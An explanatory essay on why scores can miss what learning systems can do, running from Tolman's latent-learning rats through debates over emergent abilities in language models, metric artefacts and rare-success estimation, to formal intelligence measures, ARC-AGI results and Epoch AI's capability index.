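# Capabilities that standard metrics miss while a learning system gets better at solving problems

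## What a learner can do and what its scores show

A learning system is anything that changes its behaviour with experience, such as an animal, a student, or a computer program that adjusts itself to data. People usually judge its progress by its scores, but these can mislead because a learner may be able to do things that none of them reflect. Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did, and their standard example is an experiment on rats that Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published in 1930.

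Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, describe an experiment in which three groups of rats went into a complex maze of T-junctions every day for 17 days. The experimenters counted the rats' errors on the way to a goal box. The first group always found food in the box. The second never did, and the experimenters took those rats out of the maze when they reached the box. The third found food only from Day 11 on. Until Day 11, it made as many errors as the group that never got food. Its errors then fell almost at once to about the level of the group that had always found food.

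If the delayed group had known nothing about the maze on Day 11, its errors should have fallen gradually, as the regularly fed rats' errors did in their first days. They fell quickly instead, so the rats had already learned a good deal about the maze while their error counts gave little sign of it. Psychologists call this latent learning. The unfed rats did improve somewhat, as Ormrod (2008) points out in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, so the learning was not completely hidden.

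Researchers still dispute what taught the rats. Tolman held that reward affects performance and not learning, and that rats form a "cognitive map", an internal picture of the maze's layout. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected that they oversell the result. Jensen argues that the experiments do not prove that learning can happen without reinforcement, and that the map is not the only explanation. There is room for doubt, since getting out of a maze may itself be a reward for a rat. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues reported further evidence for the map: rats whose usual route was blocked tended to choose, out of 18 other alleys, one that led towards the food. The meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that this result replicates poorly.

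Whatever taught the rats, and however they stored what they learned, on Day 10 they could do something that their scores did not reflect. A system's *capability* is what it can do under some workable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Its *performance* is what it does on a given occasion or test. The delayed group's performance reflected its capability once the rats were given food.

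Too little rest can also lower performance during practice without reducing learning. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 study by Stelmach in which people practised climbing a ladder. Those who got little rest climbed fewer rungs during training than a well-rested group, but they had caught up by a later test. A learner can also improve during practice and retain little of the improvement.

### Scores for language models

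Most of the machine evidence concerns large language models. These are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, billions of numbers that start out random.

*Loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a value of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Even a slight shift in the probabilities changes the loss. *Accuracy*, the share of answers that are right, is a cruder measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

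*Scale* means, roughly, how much went into making a model. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divide it into computation, parameters and training data, and warn that no single one is a reliable proxy for the others. For example, the model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an older model, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train.

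*Transfer* is the effect of learning in one domain on learning or performance in another, as when someone who knows Spanish picks up Italian quickly. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out a capability so that they can measure it. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, food served this purpose. Extra training can also teach the system new capabilities, so the more of it testers use, the less they can tell from the result about what the system could do beforehand.

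### Does the maze result carry over?

Two recent papers give opposite answers on whether language models show latent learning, largely because they mean different things by it.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "latent learning" to mean learning without reward in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and training makes answers with a high advantage more likely. Xiong and colleagues set the advantage to 1 for every answer, right or wrong, so the model learned from its own unchecked output. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4% to 22.3%. Further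 training with reward raised it to 41.3%, compared with 40.6% for a copy trained with reward throughout.

The comparison with the rats is loose, because a good part of the gain appeared in the scores before any reward was given and so was hardly hidden. Starting with an unrewarded phase also improved scores only slightly over using reward throughout, by 0.4 to 3.1 points across six models. One of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by more than half a point. The paper's proof that unrewarded training helps also assumes that, relative to a reference model, the policy that writes the answers already favours the more useful tokens. Such training strengthens an existing preference, which is closer to elicitation than to learning a maze.

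In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) define latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful in a later one. They argue that AI systems mostly fail at this. For example, a model trained on "X is Y's son" often cannot produce "Y is X's parent" afterwards, though the same model does so readily when the original sentence is in the prompt. In their experiments, an idealised retrieval system that returned relevant past experience to the model's context fixed many such failures.

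This limits the analogy with rats, since not every network has finished skills that the right reward would reveal. The reversal failure also clearly shows that capability depends on conditions. The model's ability to identify Y's child depends on whether the sentence is in the prompt, so a claim about that ability has to name the conditions.

### Two definitions of emergence

Researchers often discuss unforeseen capabilities under the heading of emergence, and they disagree about what the word requires.

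Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument needs both. Taken literally, the definition would include the basketball skills that NBA players have but lacked at age five, even if they developed those skills gradually.

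The definition also treats performance as capability, because in practice a model "has" an ability if it scores above chance on a particular test with a particular style of prompt. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, since better training data may lower it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, defines emergence relative to a sequence of models, a distribution of tasks and a metric. The same models may therefore show emergence on one metric but not on another, and critics have argued that some of the famous jumps are artefacts of the scoring.

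Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask for much more than a jump. They come from complexity science, where emergence means that a system has become describable in a new and shorter way. Fluid dynamics is their model case. It predicts how a liquid flows from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and can ignore the position of every molecule. For a language model, they would reserve the word for success at a task *together with* new compressed representations inside the network that account for the success. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

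- a new internal organisation that arises as the system grows and permits a simpler description;
- a rapid or discontinuous change that leaves the system newly organised;
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- capabilities from one task that serve in different ones.

A jump in scores is not enough to count as emergence. Their counterexample is a computer program that starts working only when the programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance jumps, but nobody would call that emergence. A jump is not necessary either. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, likewise defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. It adds that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for emergence.

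OthelloGPT shows how much the definitions of emergence differ. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside this small network, which learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Wei and colleagues' definition does not apply because scale played no part. Krakauer and colleagues consider it a serious candidate but are unsure, because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and they think the evidence that the network relies on that model is weak. Their stricter view is also easy to blur. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), a response to their paper, summarises emergent capabilities as competencies that "may appear suddenly with increased scale", which would again allow a sudden jump alone to count as emergence.

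Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over metrics overlooks what makes a neural network's abilities emergent, which is that they belong to the whole network and cannot be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. That may be right, but it applies to nearly everything a network does, so it doesn't help identify the abilities that a score will miss.

Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence concerns whether an ability could be predicted from the performance of smaller models, which can be checked from outputs alone. Krakauer and colleagues' definition concerns the mechanism behind the ability, and checking it requires examining the network's internals. They admit that they have no theory of which tasks require internal reorganisation and which need only a bigger model. Someone deciding whether to release a model will care about a surprising ability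 even if its mechanism turns out to be unremarkable.

### How a capability escapes a metric

A metric can be too coarse to show partial skill. Suppose a test of three-digit addition marks each answer right or wrong, and the correct sum is 579. A model that answers 578 gets the same zero as a model that answers with an unrelated word, though the first model may have most of the skill.

A learner can also have a capability without showing it, as the unfed rats did. CSET notes that asking a language model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. A test without that instruction therefore understates what such a model can do.

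Metrics can also miss a capability because it lies in a domain that nobody tests. In a 1954 experiment by Stevenson, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, children searched a set of objects for a key that would open a box, with other, irrelevant objects lying around. When Stevenson later asked the children to find irrelevant objects, they were faster if those objects had been present during the earlier search, so they had learned something that a score for finding the key would not have measured.

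Finally, a learner can be capable of more than the hardest item on a test requires. A test that stops at three-digit sums cannot distinguish a model that manages three digits from one that manages ten. Krueger's 1929 study of word lists shows the same limit in people. One group stopped studying once they could recall every word, while another continued for as many trials again. Both had reached perfect recall, so that test could not show a difference between them. When tested again up to 28 days later, the group that had kept studying remembered more.

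These failures need different fixes. Partial credit would help with the sum but not with Stevenson's children, because the test didn't cover the extra things they knew.

### Three claims about what went unmeasured

When a capability surprises people, they say the metrics missed it. This can mean that nobody measured it, that the metric in use could not have measured it, or that nothing could have measured it in advance. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim is often presented as if it supported a stronger one.

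The children in Stevenson's study illustrate the weakest claim. A test of what they knew about the irrelevant objects was easy to devise, but their knowledge went unmeasured until someone ran one. CSET's remark that we cannot predict capabilities we did not think to measure also fits this claim, although it can sound like a statement about the limits of prediction.

The rat experiment supports the middle claim. While the goal box was empty, the error count could not distinguish rats that knew the maze from rats that did not, however carefully the experimenters counted. But the experiment also counts against the strongest claim, because Tolman and Honzik could have tested a few of the rats by putting food in the box on Day 5. Later experimenters ran tests of this general kind. Seward found in 1949 that latent learning could occur after 30 minutes of free exploration, and that rats that had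 explored for longer had learned more.

The strongest claim is much harder to support because it covers every possible test, including those nobody has invented. One early measurement that works is enough to refute it for a given capability. According to CSET, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so even many failed measurements would not establish the claim, and support would have to come from theory.

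Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training can alter the outcome as much as re-randomising all the weights. Yet the loss of large models still falls along a smooth, predictable curve, so unpredictable details do not by themselves make a skill unpredictable.

"In advance" is also ambiguous. It can mean before an existing network shows the ability, when researchers can already probe that network, or before anyone has built the network, when they have only smaller models to study. Early signs found inside a small network are evidence about the first sense. They do not show whether anyone could have forecast the ability of a larger model that had not yet been built. Comparisons across model sizes test such forecasts, but a failed forecast from one benchmark is evidence against that benchmark, and another measure might have done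 better. Records of AI at work are mostly relevant to the weakest claim, since they can reveal uses that no benchmark covered.

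## How the choice of metric can make gradual learning look sudden

One of the best-known jumps in language models' scores was on three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. On the usual logarithmic scale for model size, a straight line through the first two scores would have reached only about 30% at 175 billion parameters.

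Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) propose in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve smoothly as they grow, but appear to improve suddenly because researchers score them with a metric that stays near zero for most of the improvement and then climbs steeply.

### Errors that multiply

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss, which falls smoothly as a model grows. For illustration, they assume that the loss per token is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token, *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* increases.

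Now suppose that the right answer is *L* tokens long and that the test gives a point only if every token is right. If the chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, the chance of getting the whole answer right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. A gentler metric counts the right tokens, of which there are *L* × *p* on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two compare like this:

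| *p* | Loss per token | Average tokens right, out of 10 | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens but only 11 points of exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds half as many tokens but 49 points. The figures in the last two columns could come from the same answers.

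Since *p*^*L* equals exp(−*L* × loss), the exact-match score depends on the loss summed over the whole answer. The model almost never succeeds when that sum is 7, but succeeds 37% of the time when it is 1. Scores on long answers therefore stay near zero until the loss per token is very low.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, since one missed carry can spoil several digits. They use *p*^*L* as an approximation, and it gives curves of about the right shape. These curves are steep but have no break, and gaps between model sizes make them look more abrupt than they are. When they did their analysis, the public could query GPT-3 in only four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

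### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3, OpenAI's model family from 2020, by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

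Edit distance also has a weakness. A model that has learned only to answer sums with numbers will get about one digit in ten right by luck, and will score better than a model that replies in words. Some of the smooth early progress may therefore come from learning to write numbers rather than to add them. A second check avoids this problem by keeping the strict metric and using many more test problems. With this larger test, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest GPT-3 model had an accuracy above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies. For these tasks, then, testing the small models on more problems would have shown that the ability was developing.

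For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Using an automatic measure of how sharply scores jump, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks when the right option has the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because if most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The results for LaMDA, a Google model family, are stronger evidence. Its jumps disappeared when the researchers kept the tasks and models fixed and replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which for a two-way question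 is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option.

BIG-Bench also gave chance a lot of room. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there were some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump. (The paper rounds this up to a million, which is too high, but the point stands.)

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then invented a metric that counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several classifications in a row right to earn a point.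 These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models came about that way.

### Thresholds and small samples

The image cutoff works differently from *p*^*L*, since no errors multiply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this kind of threshold to a hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Suppose her jump heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. When her average is 90 cm, she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time; at 100 cm, half the time; and at 110 cm, about 98% of the time. If her jumps varied less, the change would be sharper. A coach who recorded only whether she cleared the hurdle would see almost no improvement as her average rose from 60 cm to 90 cm.

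A small test can hide progress that the same metric would show on a larger one. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of failing 100 in a row, so zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In the ten-token example, a model with *p* = 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and a model with *p* = 0.6 about once in 165. Each would more likely than not score zero on 100 problems, and if both did, a chart would show no progress between them.

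Adding problems helps, but good ones take a lot of work to write. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead sample many answers to each problem. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Their method, PassUntil, checks each answer and stops once *r* have passed. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a first success on the 4,000th attempt gives an estimate of 1 in 4,000. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 to save computation and usually give up after 100,000 attempts.

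Researchers trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size. Successes that rare might be luck, since someone typing common words at random will eventually name a film. The researchers therefore removed films with common words as titles from a task that asks for a film's name from a string of emoji. The steady rise is better evidence of skill than any single success.

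For three tasks, the rates fitted the curve exp(−*bN*^−*a*), where *a* and *b* are positive constants. *p*^*L* has the same shape when the loss follows a power law. Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the scores of the 2.4-billion model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they forecast a success rate of 0.05987 for the first series, and the actual rate was 0.05990. That match was partly luck, since their three other forecasts by the same method missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

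PassUntil also has a statistical flaw. Its maximum likelihood estimate, *r*/*K*, is too high on average when successes are rare, because an early lucky success inflates it greatly. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. With *r* = 2, it is about 2 in 1,000. Averaging over many questions does not remove the error, and a forecast can match a later measurement if both are too high. So far, the method is also unsuitable for tests where guessing can earn points, such as multiple choice.

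### Tasks that need several skills at once

Probabilities can multiply across skills, as they do across tokens in *p*^*L*. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on simple pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the eight combinations. A small blue triangle was the hardest to produce, because it differed from every training picture in at least two features.

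Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each generated picture, and multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. If a model has the shape and size right with probability 0.9 but the colour with probability 0.1, the product is 0.08, although the average is 0.63. The model learned to produce the easier new combinations at around the 20th pass through the training data. It began to produce small blue triangles at around the 40th, when their score rose suddenly. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly, which they call deceptive. This is reasonable, because a model that draws a small red triangle has failed to draw a small blue one. The components also improved unevenly, and the product stayed low because the model was poor at changing colours until late in training.

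They also give a simple model in which a task needs *n* skills and, in each time step, the learner has a probability *p* of acquiring each skill it still lacks. The chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. If *p* = 0.05 and the task needs ten skills, then after 20 steps the learner has a 64% chance of having any given skill but only a 1% chance of having all ten. The chance of having all ten rises to 25% after 40 steps and 62% after 60. The wait grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so tasks that need many skills do not come much later than tasks that need a few. A learner that is close to having all the basic skills may therefore become able to do many tasks that combine them within a short time. The model is cleaner than real training because it assumes that skills arrive independently and are never lost.

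Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe more gradual learning for language. They assume that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow a "because" and know something about councils and protests. They measure a model's competence at a set of skills by the share of questions it answers correctly about texts that require all of them.

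Arora and Goyal's theory depends on the *excess* loss, the part above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. In a formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, that minimum is 1.61. Raising the training data from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the data-dependent part of the loss from 0.34 to 0.18. This nearly halves that part of the excess, but it looks like a small change on a chart of the total loss. If mistakes of understanding track the excess, as they assume, loss is another metric on which a large improvement can look minor.

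Arora and Goyal prove that if a tenfold scale-up halves the excess loss, the larger model will be at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. After another tenfold scale-up, the same holds for sets of four. These are lower bounds, so real models may do better. Arora and Goyal call the process "slow emergence", and their theory does not predict a jump. But it does imply that a model can acquire combinations of skills that its training data never contained, since 10,000 skills form more than 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for any training corpus or benchmark to cover.

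### Jumps under gentler metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove every jump comes from the metric. But in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer goes well beyond the rescored arithmetic results when he says of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

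Some results don't fit this argument. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to BIG-Bench tasks on which metrics with partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size. On one task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself abruptly departs from its earlier trend. Wei also cites tasks on which models get worse with size before they suddenly improve. A metric that only stretches a smooth improvement cannot turn it into a decline, so these cases require another explanation.

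*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and uses continuous measures instead, such as the length of the words a model produces. It reports that several of these measures changed abruptly together, and argues that the models really did reorganise. A continuous measure can still make gradual learning look sudden, since *p*^*L* is continuous too. But several different measures would be unlikely to change abruptly at the same point just because of how each was calculated.

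Hu and colleagues found another exception using PassUntil itself. On five of eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, success rates grew faster than their curve predicts. The smallest models never succeeded on the other three, even in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the success rates of several steps would not explain the faster growth if each step follows the curve. The curve already accounts for multiplication across tokens, and Hu and colleagues prove that combining such steps makes growth slower than the curve, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall success rate. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as the network grows. This fits the data, but they tested it only by fitting curves, with 20 questions per task, and did not look for the mechanisms. They also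 fitted the curves after they had the results, rather than forecasting performance on these five tasks.

### When only the whole answer counts

Even where a more lenient metric removes a jump, people may still care about the strict one. Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and credit for 37 is both unhelpful and arbitrary. Edit distance, for instance, treats 578 and 979 as equally close to a correct answer of 579. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1 job in 100. At 99% the worker finishes about 37, and at 99.9% about 90. Small gains in reliability therefore produce a large rise in finished jobs, which matters to whoever needs the work done.

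This does not show that the rise was unforeseeable. The gentler metric is valuable if it lets someone predict the strict one, which Wei agrees would be very significant. But his own paper on emergent abilities had shown that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, and he notes that this did not enable him and his co-authors to predict when accuracy would rise. The HumanEval forecast is a modest success of the kind he asked for, because Hu and colleagues forecast the strict score before the larger model existed. Schaeffer and colleagues did most of their rescoring after the jumps were known.

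Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Li says the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. For addition, the formula *p*^*L* partly addresses this objection, because the tester knows that the answer is a string of digits and can score each one.

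Windows on Theory argues that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. In that case, nobody knows which component skills to measure in the smaller models. Even someone who could forecast a model's loss exactly might be unable to name the tasks that it will solve but a model trained with a tenth of the computation will not.

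## Whether general capability can be put on one scale

Forecasters who cannot predict which tasks a future model will solve may still hope to predict its overall capability. This requires a scale that does not depend on any single test. Computer scientists have tried to define general ability from first principles and, more recently, to estimate it from benchmark scores.

### Reward in every computable environment

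*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game or problem that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

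They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data.

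IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. This is reasonable for a measure of generality, but it means superhuman skill in one domain can leave the score almost unchanged.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever, with no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test, a task they describe as "not straightforward".

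The length of a program also depends on its language, or what Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine" that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. In a language with built-in commands for chess, the chess environment would have a short description, so Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents.

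Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a much worse general result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine, and showed how to choose another machine that gives a huge weight to an environment where departing from a chosen policy brings zero reward forever. With such machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". These machines are contrived, but excluding them would require a rule for which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter offered none.

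Other papers also criticize the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that justification, 2^(−K) is one of many possible weightings, and another could rank the same agents differently.

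### How much a system learns from how little

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to add up. A developer can "buy" skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, so a high score need not mean that the system could learn anything new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

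skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to an average in which the more valued tasks count for more. *Priors* are the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeated or irrelevant examples add nothing. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally hard to generalise for both. If one needed priors and experience of 0.3 in total and the other needed 0.9, the first contributes three times as much.

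*Generalisation difficulty* measures how far a real solution differs from the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a new point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Storing the points gave no advantage in training and helped only on the new point, which is close to what Lampinen and colleagues mean by latent learning.

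Chollet's formula measures information by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. It also depends on which tasks the evaluator values. Chollet accepts this and argues, against Legg and Hutter, that tasks relevant to humans are the only range people can meaningfully assess at present. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

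Two systems with equal scores may differ greatly in how fast they learn something new, and this is the part of the proposal that is useful for understanding hidden capabilities. A simpler way to measure this difference is effective data, the amount of extra training data that would help as much as the earlier learning does.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a benchmark called ARC to put the idea into practice. Its puzzles avoid language and learned symbols, and assume only "core knowledge", the basic notions of objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on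 the second version, ARC-AGI-2. A more elaborate system built on another model scored 54%.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When it came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. Newer models did little better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

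By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores because the result depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. Almost nothing in the spring's near-zero scores had suggested that a model would do this well so soon, and testing with only the standard harness would have missed much of what Astra could do.

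ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, which makes it closer to Chollet's definition than most benchmarks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. With the second harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

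But the count covers only experience within the game, not prior knowledge. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and a model trained on huge amounts of text and code surely has more. Astra learned these games with less practice than a typical successful player, but the two did not start with the same knowledge. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

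### Estimating capability from many benchmarks

Neither definition gives a practical way to place hundreds of language models on a scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead gives each model the single number that best accounts for the scores the models already have. The method comes from item response theory, which psychometricians developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The scores of students who took both exams show how much harder one is than the other, which lets the examiner compare students who took only one.

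Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

- score(*m*, *b*) is the score, from 0 to 1, that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*.
- *C_m* is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α_*b* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
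- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on it and model B scores 27%. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, A is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and B is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

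The same two scores imply a different gap in capability when a benchmark's slope is different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with a slope of 0.08, and the first version of ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Two models that scored 88% and 27% on WeirdML would be about 37 points apart on the capability scale (3 ÷ 0.08), but the same scores on ARC-AGI would put them only about 14 points apart.

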